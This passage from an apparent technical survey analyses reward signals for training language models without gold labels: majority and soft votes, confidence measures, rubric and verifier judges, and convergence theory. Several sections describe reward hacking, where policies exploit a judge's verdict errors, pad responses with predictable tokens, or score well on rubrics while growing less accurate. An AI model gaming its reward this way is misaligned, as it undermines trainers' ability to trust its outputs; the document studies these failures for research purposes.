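Numbers are easy to compare, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use entropy minimized policy optimization (EMPO), which groups answers by meaning before counting them. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer is compared with one member of each existing cluster and joins the first one that matches, or starts a new cluster if none does. An answer's reward is the fraction of the sampled answers that are in its cluster, which is the soft vote in the table.

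The name refers to semantic entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the rollouts. With natural logarithms, H is 0 when all eight rollouts agree, 0.97 for the 4-3-1 split, and 2.08 when all eight differ. EMPO skips prompts with very high entropy, where the answers are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where further training risks overconfidence. The reward minimizes entropy only approximately, because it uses p where an exact version would use log p. Rewarding p raises Σ p², the probability that two independent rollouts agree.

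Fixed rules can compare answers in mathematics. For free text, Zhang and colleagues use a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained to check answers against a reference. They first tried a 300-million-parameter model, but it clustered answers poorly and reward hacking was frequent during training. They argue that the comparison model is not a judge because it only checks whether two answers match, not whether either is right. That difference is real, but the model's output still determines the reward, so the policy can exploit its mistakes. EMPO therefore loses part of the advantage of consensus rewards on free text.

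The free text was also fairly short, since Zhang and colleagues removed questions that contained "prove" or "proof" or had reference answers longer than 128 characters. This filtering used the reference answers, although the reward did not.

For longer responses, it is unclear what to vote on. Attempts to prove a given statement all end with that statement, so agreement on the conclusion is no evidence that any of the proofs is valid. Correct proofs may also have few intermediate steps in common. Good essays on the same subject can defend different positions, so a vote on their main claim would reward the most common opinion regardless of how well each essay argued for it. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, cite long free-form questions as a reason to prefer confidence rewards, which don't require comparing answers.

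### Changing who votes: Co-rewarding

In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), also called Co-Reward, the policy answers a question and a rephrased version of it. The answer that wins the vote on each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. The reward given by He and colleagues is the sum of both votes, but in the equations of *Co-rewarding* only the vote on the other version counts.

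Suppose the original question gives the 4-3-1 split above, while the rephrased one gives two rollouts for A, five for B and one for C. B wins on the rephrased question, so the three B rollouts on the original get an advantage of +1.29. A wins on the original, so on the rephrased question the two A rollouts get +1.73 and the five B rollouts get −0.58. One update therefore makes B more likely while the other makes A more likely, so an answer that wins under only one wording gains less than it would from an ordinary vote, whether or not it is correct. If A wins under both wordings, the rewards are the same as in TTRL, and the method reinforces A even if it is wrong.

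A second version keeps the original wording of the question but takes the vote over rollouts from a slowly updated copy of the policy, similar to NOVER's scorer. The current policy receives a reward for matching the result, so a sudden shift in its answers cannot immediately change the labels. This version requires a second set of rollouts. A third version combines the slow copy with the rephrased questions.

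### Ignoring weak votes: SCRL

GRPO gives rewarded rollouts larger advantages when fewer of them are rewarded, so it reinforces each rollout behind the leading answer more strongly when that answer has few votes. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), therefore gives a positive label only if the leading answer has at least 37.5% of the rollouts and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points.

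SCRL also gives negative labels, on the theory that some wrong answers are easier to identify than the right one. An answer gets a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the rollouts and the policy was at least as uncertain as average when writing them. The second condition is meant to protect rare answers that may be correct. The full reward is

r = p × 1[positive label] + (p − 0.125) × 1[negative label] − 0.1 × (H_answer − H_group)

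where p is the answer's share, H_answer is the mean token entropy (defined below) of the rollouts that gave it, and H_group is the mean over the whole group.

The 4-3-1 split narrowly misses both kinds of label, since A leads by exactly 12.5 points and C has exactly 12.5% of the rollouts. Only the entropy term remains, so on such a prompt SCRL keeps training the policy but switches from a consensus reward to a confidence reward. Yan and colleagues describe the entropy term as a gentle bias toward less uncertain responses. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the other terms are zero, it scales even small entropy differences up to full strength.

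### Weighting the votes: from SCOPE to CoRE

Other methods keep every vote but give more weight to confident rollouts. SCOPE, from *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each vote by the rollout's average confidence per reasoning step. In the paper's example, eight rollouts split 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 across five answers, and the correct answer gets two votes. It beats the answer with three votes if its rollouts are on average more than 1.5 times as confident.

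*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) introduces DARE, a soft vote. DARE divides each answer's count by the mean token entropy of its rollouts, and the answer's share of the total is its reward. It then adds a bonus for rare but confident answers and drops answers with very small shares. In an example where a wrong answer has seven votes and the correct one has four, the correct answer gets a base reward of 0.24 instead of 0.

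CoRE, which Mehrish and Vascon (2026) describe in *CoRE*, also takes account of the reasoning. The method dates from August 2026 and works in four steps:

1. Link two rollouts only if they give the same answer.
2. Make the link stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the policy was confident in both. A rollout's confidence weight is exp((c − c_max)/τ), where c is its mean log-probability per token, c_max is the highest in the group, and τ controls how much confidence matters.
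3. Give every rollout an equal share of a fixed total. Then repeatedly multiply each share by the support that the rollout gets from its links, and rescale. The shares gather on one group of rollouts that support one another.
4. Use that group's answer as the pseudo-label. Reward each rollout for the strength of its links to the group, and reduce the weight of the whole question if the group is only loosely linked.

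In the 4-3-1 split, each A rollout starts with three links, each B rollout with two, and the C rollout with none. If all links are equally strong, A grows faster and wins. B can win only if its links are more than 3/2 times as strong as A's. In general, a minority of n rollouts can beat a majority of m only if its links are more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as strong. For 8 against 24, the factor is about 3.3. Mehrish and Vascon conclude that similar reasoning alone will rarely overturn a vote, and that lowering the threshold requires the confidence weights.

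Unlike a soft vote, CoRE's graded reward gives 0 to every rollout with a losing answer, as TTRL does, because it has no links between different answers. The grading only distinguishes among rollouts that gave the winning answer. The similarity measure compares words and phrases, not logic, so rollouts that repeat one mistake in the same words can form a very strong group.

### Four measures of confidence

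Confidence rewards don't require extracting an answer. Let p_t be the policy's probability distribution over the next token at position t, y_t the token generated at that position, T the number of tokens in the rollout, and V the vocabulary size.

Intuitor, from Zhao and colleagues, uses *self-certainty*, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. RENT, from Prabhudesai and colleagues, uses *token-level entropy*, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) introduces RLSC, which rewards the probability of the whole sequence. EM-RL, from a 2025 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, has a token-level version and a *trajectory-level* version, which uses the log-probability of the sequence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes EM-RL as one of three ways to minimize entropy,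 alongside direct fine-tuning and an adjustment made while the model generates text.

| Reward | Formula | Normalized for length? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | −(1/TV) Σ_t Σ_v log(V × p_t(v)) | Yes |
| Token-level entropy (RENT, EM-RL) | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v) | Yes |
| Trajectory-level entropy (EM-RL) | Σ_t log p_t(y_t) | Not in this form |
| Sequence probability (RLSC) | p_1(y_1) × … × p_T(y_T) | No |

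The third reward is a log-probability. Its name includes "entropy" because its average over rollouts is the negative entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) calls this entropy "sequence entropy" and points out that it treats valid and invalid reasoning alike.

The next table applies the measures to a single position with a vocabulary of four tokens. Higher values mean more confidence in every column.

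| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Log-probability if the policy writes the first token | Log-probability if it writes the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.59 | −0.16 | −3.00 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | −0.79 | −0.71 | −4.61 |

In the second row, one token is much more likely than any other. In the third, two tokens are about equally likely and the rest have almost no probability. The policy is more confident in the second row as measured by entropy, but more confident in the third as measured by self-certainty, because entropy weights each token by its probability while self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so self-certainty mostly measures how little probability the policy gives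 to tokens it was never likely to write. Prabhudesai and colleagues express the same contrast as two KL divergences in opposite directions.

Self-certainty and entropy at a given position do not depend on which token the policy samples there. If it samples a token with probability 0.01, the log-probability drops sharply but the other two stay the same at that position, although the distributions at later positions may change. Sequence probability is the exponential of the summed log-probability, so both rank rollouts in the same order, but GRPO can give the same rollouts very different advantages depending on which is used as the reward.

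### What length does to each measure

Measures that add or multiply over tokens favor short responses. If every token has probability 0.90, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −10.5. A 200-token response scores lower, at −12.4, even if each of its tokens has a higher probability, 0.94. Averaging per token ranks the longer response higher. The choice therefore matters, and accounts of EM-RL differ on which version it uses. He and colleagues list both of its rewards as averages, but their text also describes the trajectory-level one as the total log-probability. Zhao and colleagues describe the token-level reward as a sum.

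Averaging entropy over tokens can also reward padding. A policy can lower the mean entropy of a 100-token response from 0.50 to 0.275 by adding 100 predictable tokens with a mean entropy of 0.05, even if they add no information. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work found it less biased toward long responses than entropy or perplexity. They expected the policy to raise it by reasoning in more detail, which would increase the model's confidence in the final answer. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so adding predictable tokens raises it too.

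Sequence probability has the opposite problem on long responses, for the same reason as VeriFree's product on long reference answers. Its average over rollouts is Σ π(y)², the probability that two independent rollouts are identical. This is EMPO's objective with every distinct text in its own cluster, so RLSC amounts to a soft vote in which only exact copies count as agreement. Two long rollouts almost never match exactly, even when they reach the same answer.

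Intuitor and RENT use their scores in GRPO in place of the gold reward. Both average the score over all tokens in the response, although Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens, around the final answer, correlated best with accuracy.

### Selective Internal Feedback

A mean can hide a great deal of variation within a response. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, replace mean self-certainty with a series of comparisons. Their method, SIF, appeared in October 2026:

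1. Compute the self-certainty at every token of a rollout and sort the values from highest to lowest.
2. Take the mean within several windows spread along this ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. Leave out rollouts that are too short to fill the windows.
3. Compare every pair of rollouts on the same prompt, window by window. One rollout beats another if it has the higher mean in at least a set number of windows.
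4. Give a reward of 1 to rollouts that beat at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.

Suppose four windows cover each rollout completely, and a rollout must have the higher mean in at least three to win. One rollout has window means of 30, 20, 10 and 2, and another has 24, 21, 12 and 4. Intuitor would rank the first higher because its overall mean is 15.5, against 15.25 for the second. SIF ranks the second higher because it leads in every window but the top one, so a few extremely certain tokens can no longer make up for lower certainty everywhere else.

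In SIF, the windows vote on which of two rollouts is more certain, not on which answer is most common. The answers are not used, so two rollouts with the same answer can get different rewards. The three-quarters rule requires a rollout in a group of eight to beat six of the other seven, and at most three can do so if a win takes more than half of the windows. In TTRL all eight can earn a reward of 1, which produces no update, whereas SIF can still reward some and not others.

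### When agreement and certainty disagree

Consensus rewards rely on the policy's most common answer usually being correct, while confidence rewards rely on its more confident rollouts being correct more often. Either condition can hold without the other, because agreement depends on an answer's total probability over all the reasoning that could lead to it, while confidence depends on the token probabilities along a single line of reasoning. For example, many low-confidence rollouts can reach one answer while a few high-confidence ones reach another.

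In the earlier example, the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, and a policy that forgets that 2 is prime gets 75. Suppose five rollouts test each number, go back and forth on whether to include 1 and 2, and reach 77 with a mean log-probability of −0.40 per token, while three others list the odd primes directly and reach 75 with a mean of −0.15.

| Answer | Rollouts | Mean log-probability per token | Advantage under a hard vote | Advantage under mean log-probability |
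|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (correct) | 5 | −0.40 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 75 | 3 | −0.15 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The two rewards push the policy in exactly opposite directions. Here the vote is right, whereas in SCOPE's example the confident minority was.

Combining the two signals does not settle which one to trust. In CoRE, a minority of three needs links more than (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2 times as strong to outweigh a majority of five. If the reasoning is equally similar within both groups, the confidence gap of 0.25 multiplies the strength of the minority's links by exp(0.25/τ), which exceeds 2 when τ is below about 0.36. CoRE would then overturn a correct vote and train the policy to answer 75. A higher τ would avoid this but make CoRE less able to choose a correct minority answer.

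## Rewards from a learned judge

The three common kinds of learned judge are a reward model that outputs a single number, a verifier that compares an answer with a reference, and a judge that applies a list of criteria.

### Reward models trained on preferences

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number s(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that labelers prefer the first response:

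P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(s(x, y_1) − s(x, y_2)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelers' choice:

loss = −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected))

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and the update would push them further toward the right order.

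The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, as Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. Such a shift does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean.

Once trained, a reward model needs no reference answer. It can reward clarity or tact if the labelers noticed and preferred these qualities. Rewards without a learned judge have no comparable way to do this. Two tactful replies may have no answer in common for a vote to count, and a policy can be very certain of a rude reply, so rewarding its certainty would not reliably favor tact. But nobody writes down what a reward model's score stands for, so it is hard to find out why a response scored well.

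### Verifiers that compare an answer with a reference

A generative verifier compares an answer with a reference, as an exact-match rule does, but tolerates differences in wording. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer is 4.9 J and the policy writes 4.9 N·m. The units are equivalent, but a rule-based checker rejects the answer.

Their verifier has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, writes some reasoning of its own, and ends with "true" or "false". It does not see the policy's reasoning. Ma and colleagues built it as follows:

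1. Collect questions with human-written answers from educational websites, and keep those with short answers that a model can check.
2. Have Gemini 2.0, a much larger Google model, write candidate answers and mark whether each one matches the reference.
3. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on these examples so that it learns to reason about a match and give a verdict.

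Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the small verifier accepted 78.7% and a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The sample contains no answers that Gemini rejected, so these figures measure only how often each one misses acceptable answers. The small verifier was also trained on Gemini's outputs, so the comparison partly measures how well it imitates Gemini.

The main advantage of a learned judge over a reference-likelihood reward is that it can credit paraphrases. In the earlier example, where the reference answer was 8/5, VeriFree gave a reward of only 0.05 to reasoning that nearly always led to 1.6. A learned verifier can accept 1.6 as correct. However, Ma and colleagues subtract up to 0.5 from the reward for an accepted answer when its length differs from the reference's, so a correct but wordy paraphrase can still lose half its reward.

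### Judges that apply a rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model check each criterion separately and compute

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. An exact-match reward is the special case with a single criterion.

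One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction can cause harm. Suppose a response works out the 780 and recommends 150, but does not explain why the first dose is smaller. On three criteria from the prompt's rubric, it scores as follows:

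| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | 0 |

The reward is 10/14, or 0.71. Neither a gold reward nor a vote on the final dose could give partial credit. Reference-likelihood rewards can also give partial credit, but they measure how predictable the reference text is, which is a much less reliable indicator of how much of the answer is right.

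Rubrics still often depend on reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues gave language models the reference answer for each prompt and had them write a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. They tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Policies scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics written from reference answers, 32.0% with rubrics written by a model without them, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. A rubric can cover qualities that no reference answer contains, but a rubric written without a reference seems to be a weaker guide to an answer's content.

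*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rubrics that mark which criteria a program can check, such as a time or a list. A language model judges only the remaining criteria.

True-or-false verdicts often give several rollouts the same reward. With three criteria weighted 5, 5 and 4, only six different rewards are possible, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared such verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger of the two judges, even though that judge's ratings matched the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. More accurate judgments do not always train a better policy, because the rewards must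 also differ between the rollouts in a group.

However, graded scores can distort the criteria's weights. If a judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response meets one criterion but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, the first criterion has four times as much influence, even if both have equal weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this effect, which can occur even when the judge correctly identifies which responses meet each criterion.

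### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion (a *verdict error*) or because the criteria misstate what the trainers want (a *specification error*).

The bicarbonate example can show both. Suppose the judge treats recommending 150 mEq as proof of knowing why, and marks the third criterion as met. This verdict error raises the reward from 0.71 to 1, and a more careful judge would avoid it.

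One response might apply the formula and recommend the full 780 mEq, while another recommends 150 mEq without any working. Each meets one criterion of weight 5, so both get 5/14, or 0.36. Every verdict is correct, but the reward does not distinguish the dangerous dose from the safe one. A better judge would not fix this, because the fault is in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then evaluated the responses. When the panel applied the same rubric, its disagreements with the training judge pointed to verdict errors. Comparing the panel's preferences with and without the rubric revealed specification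 errors.

The verdict errors fell into three groups. In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response had left unstated, as in the bicarbonate example. In 29%, it accepted a response that only gave a related idea or matched the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Policies learn to exploit these errors, so a weak judge becomes less reliable as training goes on.

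The choice of judge can matter a lot even when the rubric is fixed. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score was 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. Averaging two judges' ratings gave 0.307, lower than the score with the best single judge. The score rose to 0.347 when they also excluded the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the two judges disagreed most. Combining judges in these ways can reduce verdict errors, but all the judges still apply the same rubric.

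Mahmoud and colleagues found clear specification errors in the medical run with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. Training raised completeness by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91 on the same kind of scale.

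The panel's overall preference can also be wrong. But Liu and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to favor long responses, and the trained policy wrote much longer ones. That bias should have helped the trained policy, so its losses are more convincing.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded responses for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being true or for leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should include than all the ways an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not retrain with a different balance of criteria. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so verdict errors explain much of the fall but not all of it.

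Adding criteria for what a response must avoid, often called pitfalls, may not be enough to fix this. The bicarbonate rubric has one, with a weight of −1, for recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk. Subtracting it lowers the dangerous response from 5/14 to 4/14. But another criterion in the same rubric gives 3 points for using the patient's data. If the dangerous response uses the data and the bare correct one does not, the dangerous one again scores higher, 7/17 to 5/17. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, uses a stricter rule, under which a violated pitfall cancels all credit from the answer and the other criteria.

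Pitfalls in a rubric help only if they describe mistakes the policy makes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the language model had written pitfalls too vague to penalize the policy's actual failures.

Verifiers and reward models are subject to the same two errors. A verifier can correctly match an answer to a wrong reference, which is a specification error. Ma and colleagues dropped questions that Gemini failed in all eight attempts, partly to remove faulty references, although this presumably also removed some hard questions with correct references. The copied summaries that Ziegler and colleagues observed also look like a specification error, since the reward model had correctly learned what the labelers preferred.

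### The policy as its own judge

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the rubric judge. They argue that language models are often better at evaluating responses than at writing them, so a policy can learn from its own verdicts. They also use the gradient of the verdict's log-probability to compute how strongly each token in the response influenced the verdict, and divide the reward among the tokens accordingly.

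The frozen copy of the policy is a learned judge, because it gets a separate prompt with a criterion from outside the policy and has to answer true or false. It can therefore make both kinds of error. A confidence reward also comes from the model that writes the responses, but it uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens. Freezing the copy prevents training from raising the reward by making the judge more lenient.

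By contrast, the frozen scorer in Gurung and Lapata's story-writing method is not a judge, because nobody asks it for an evaluation.

### Judges trained without human labels

Other researchers train judges without any human verdicts or preferences. These are still learned judges, so a trained model has to score every rollout during reinforcement learning, which takes computation, and the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes. They can also score a single response to a new prompt without a reference answer or a vote, which is the main advantage of learned judges.

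**Step-by-step judges.** A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Training one normally requires step labels, which either come from people or are inferred from a known final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's own token probabilities instead. The method inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability the model assigns to each sign. If the plus sign has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after steps 1, 2 and 3, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The probability is 0.22 for no error, 0.18 for a first error at step 2 and 0.10 for one at step 1.

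Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together, so that the labels on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Giving every solution the same error position could score very well, so they added a correction. They then trained a separate judge to find the positions with the highest joint score. On competition problems from the Omni-MATH set, the judge's F1 score for locating the first error (a combined accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions) was 39.8, compared with 26.6 for the same base model scoring each solution alone.

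**Judges trained on web text.** Fan and colleagues cut passages of mathematical web text in two. They train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the true continuation of each opening as the chosen response and the continuations of other passages as rejected ones. With this reward model, GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH. Two reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs gave 41.9% and 43.9%.

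About 13 of the 15 points gained did not require training the reward model on the 11 million tokens of unlabeled web text. In a control experiment, the same reward model without that training brought the policy to 39.9%. This suggests that the benchmark is a weak test of reward model quality.

**Labels found by internal coherence.** Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

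U = α × Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as rating A above B and also B above A. Without this penalty, giving every example the same label can score well. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise U and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

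This applies the idea behind consensus rewards to the judge's training data, but ICM looks for agreement among labels on thousands of different examples.

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave this assistant about the same average score as one trained with human labels, scoring it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on ICM labels reached 71.3 to 75.4% accuracy on moral judgments, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

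Labels can be coherent without expressing the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's preferences among poems have nothing to do with the sun. A judge trained on such labels could reproduce those preferences perfectly and still reward the wrong poems, which is a specification error.

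Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found the same problem in more realistic data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead, because it was more prominent to the model. They tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, not ICM itself, but no method they tried was reliable, even when combined with labeled data from easier tasks.

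## What theory predicts each reward will teach

Any of these rewards can go into the same training objective, and the best possible policy for that objective has an exact formula. The formula shows what a reward would teach if training worked perfectly, which helps distinguish faults in the reward from faults in the training.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty maximizes the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Write π_0 for the starting model. The solution is

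π*(y | x) = π_0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, a response with a reward of 1 gains a factor of about 2.7 over a response with a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response that the starting model would never write stays at zero whatever its reward.

Real training only moves toward this optimum, in small and noisy steps. The formula also treats every prompt separately, although the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

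### Where repeated voting leads

He and colleagues apply the formula to TTRL's majority vote. Let p be the total probability of all responses that end in the winning answer. They all get a reward of 1, so one round of training changes p to

p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). Suppose β = 1, a wrong answer leads with a probability of 0.40, and the correct answer has 0.30. If every round reaches its optimum, the probabilities are:

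| Round | Leading answer under the vote | Correct answer under the vote | Correct answer under a gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The continued rise depends on the derivation's assumption that each round measures the KL penalty from the current policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the same vote would give the same optimum every time, and the leading answer would stop at 0.64.

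That stopping point helps little in practice when β is small. He et al. use no KL penalty by default, and in the runs where they add one, β is 0.005. The odds could then grow by a factor of e^200, even with the original model as the penalty's reference. The formula suggests that the penalty had little effect because it was too weak, though He et al. attribute this to competing pressures on the policy.

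A soft vote leads to the same result more slowly. In the example, suppose the remaining 0.30 is spread over answers too rare to matter. Over three rounds, the leading answer rises from 0.40 to 0.46, 0.53 and 0.60. The correct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.31, stays there for a round, then falls to 0.28.

Du and colleagues argue that frequency-based rewards avoid a bias in majority voting. They assume in their proof that rollouts are correlated through a hidden variable, which is doubtful for rollouts sampled independently on one prompt. The bias exists even without that assumption, since with many rollouts the average vote reward is the leading answer's probability, 0.40 here, while the average gold reward is 0.30. The soft vote without DARE's additions only delays the resulting error.

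### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions:

1. The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
2. Every update raises its probability.

Convergence is geometric. Near the end, a round that reaches its optimum multiplies the probability of all other answers, 1 − p, by e^(−1/β), or 0.37 at β = 1. If an update covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor is 0.94. In the limit, the policy writes only responses that end in the initial majority answer, and these keep their relative probabilities from the starting model.

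Accuracy on each training prompt therefore ends at 1 or 0. Average accuracy rises or falls to the share of prompts on which the starting model's most probable answer was correct, and pass@k ends at the same value. If the theorem held exactly, training with the voting reward could make a single rollout at most as accurate as the starting model's vote over many rollouts.

The second assumption is too weak as stated. A probability that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.60. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to the optimum.

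He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed. Its probability started between 6.6% and 15.1%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and passed 98% by step 50.

This supports the theorem for large votes, but the ordinary runs use only eight rollouts. An answer with a probability of 6.6% would be missing from 58% of groups of that size, and one with a probability of 15.1% would be missing from 27%. The first assumption is therefore doubtful on problems where the policy starts out very uncertain, and more reasonable where one answer is much more likely than the others.

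In another check, they collected eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the majority labels, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The vote reward reached 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. The theorem does not predict this drop because it only describes how the model's answers to each prompt move toward that prompt's majority answer, not how the updates can damage its answers to other prompts.

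### Confidence rewards

In a proof sketch, He and colleagues extend the argument to confidence rewards. If a more probable response always gets a higher reward, each update widens the gap in probability between two responses, which maintains or increases the difference in their rewards. They exclude self-certainty because an improbable response can also score highly on it.

The condition also fails for other rewards. As shown earlier, a long response can have a higher mean log-probability per token than a more probable short one. Token-level entropy can also rank a less probable response higher. Both rewards favor sharper token distributions, but the argument does not establish which response the policy will converge to. The argument works better when the reward is the probability of the whole sequence, or its logarithm without averaging over tokens.

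Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyze the unaveraged log-probability in detail, using the frozen starting model as the scorer. Substituting this reward into the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three responses with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A smaller β concentrates more probability on the first response.

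Freezing the scorer matters. If the current policy π supplies the log-probability, as in most confidence rewards, the objective becomes

E[log π] − β E[log π − log π_0] = (1 − β) E[log π] + β E[log π_0]

When β is below 1, both terms on the right are highest for a policy that always writes the starting model's most probable response. The penalty then creates no optimum between the starting model and that policy, even when the original model remains its reference.

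An experiment by He and colleagues is consistent with this amplification. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, training strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, it changed whether the model's greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token) was correct.

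### What the starting model must already cover

Self-training can't add information that the model lacks, but Huang and colleagues explain how it can still help. Finding a model's most probable response is computationally hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. Training can do the search in advance, so that the model later produces the most probable responses directly. Greedy decoding is certain to find a response whose probability is above 1/2, so sharpening doesn't need to raise that probability to 1.

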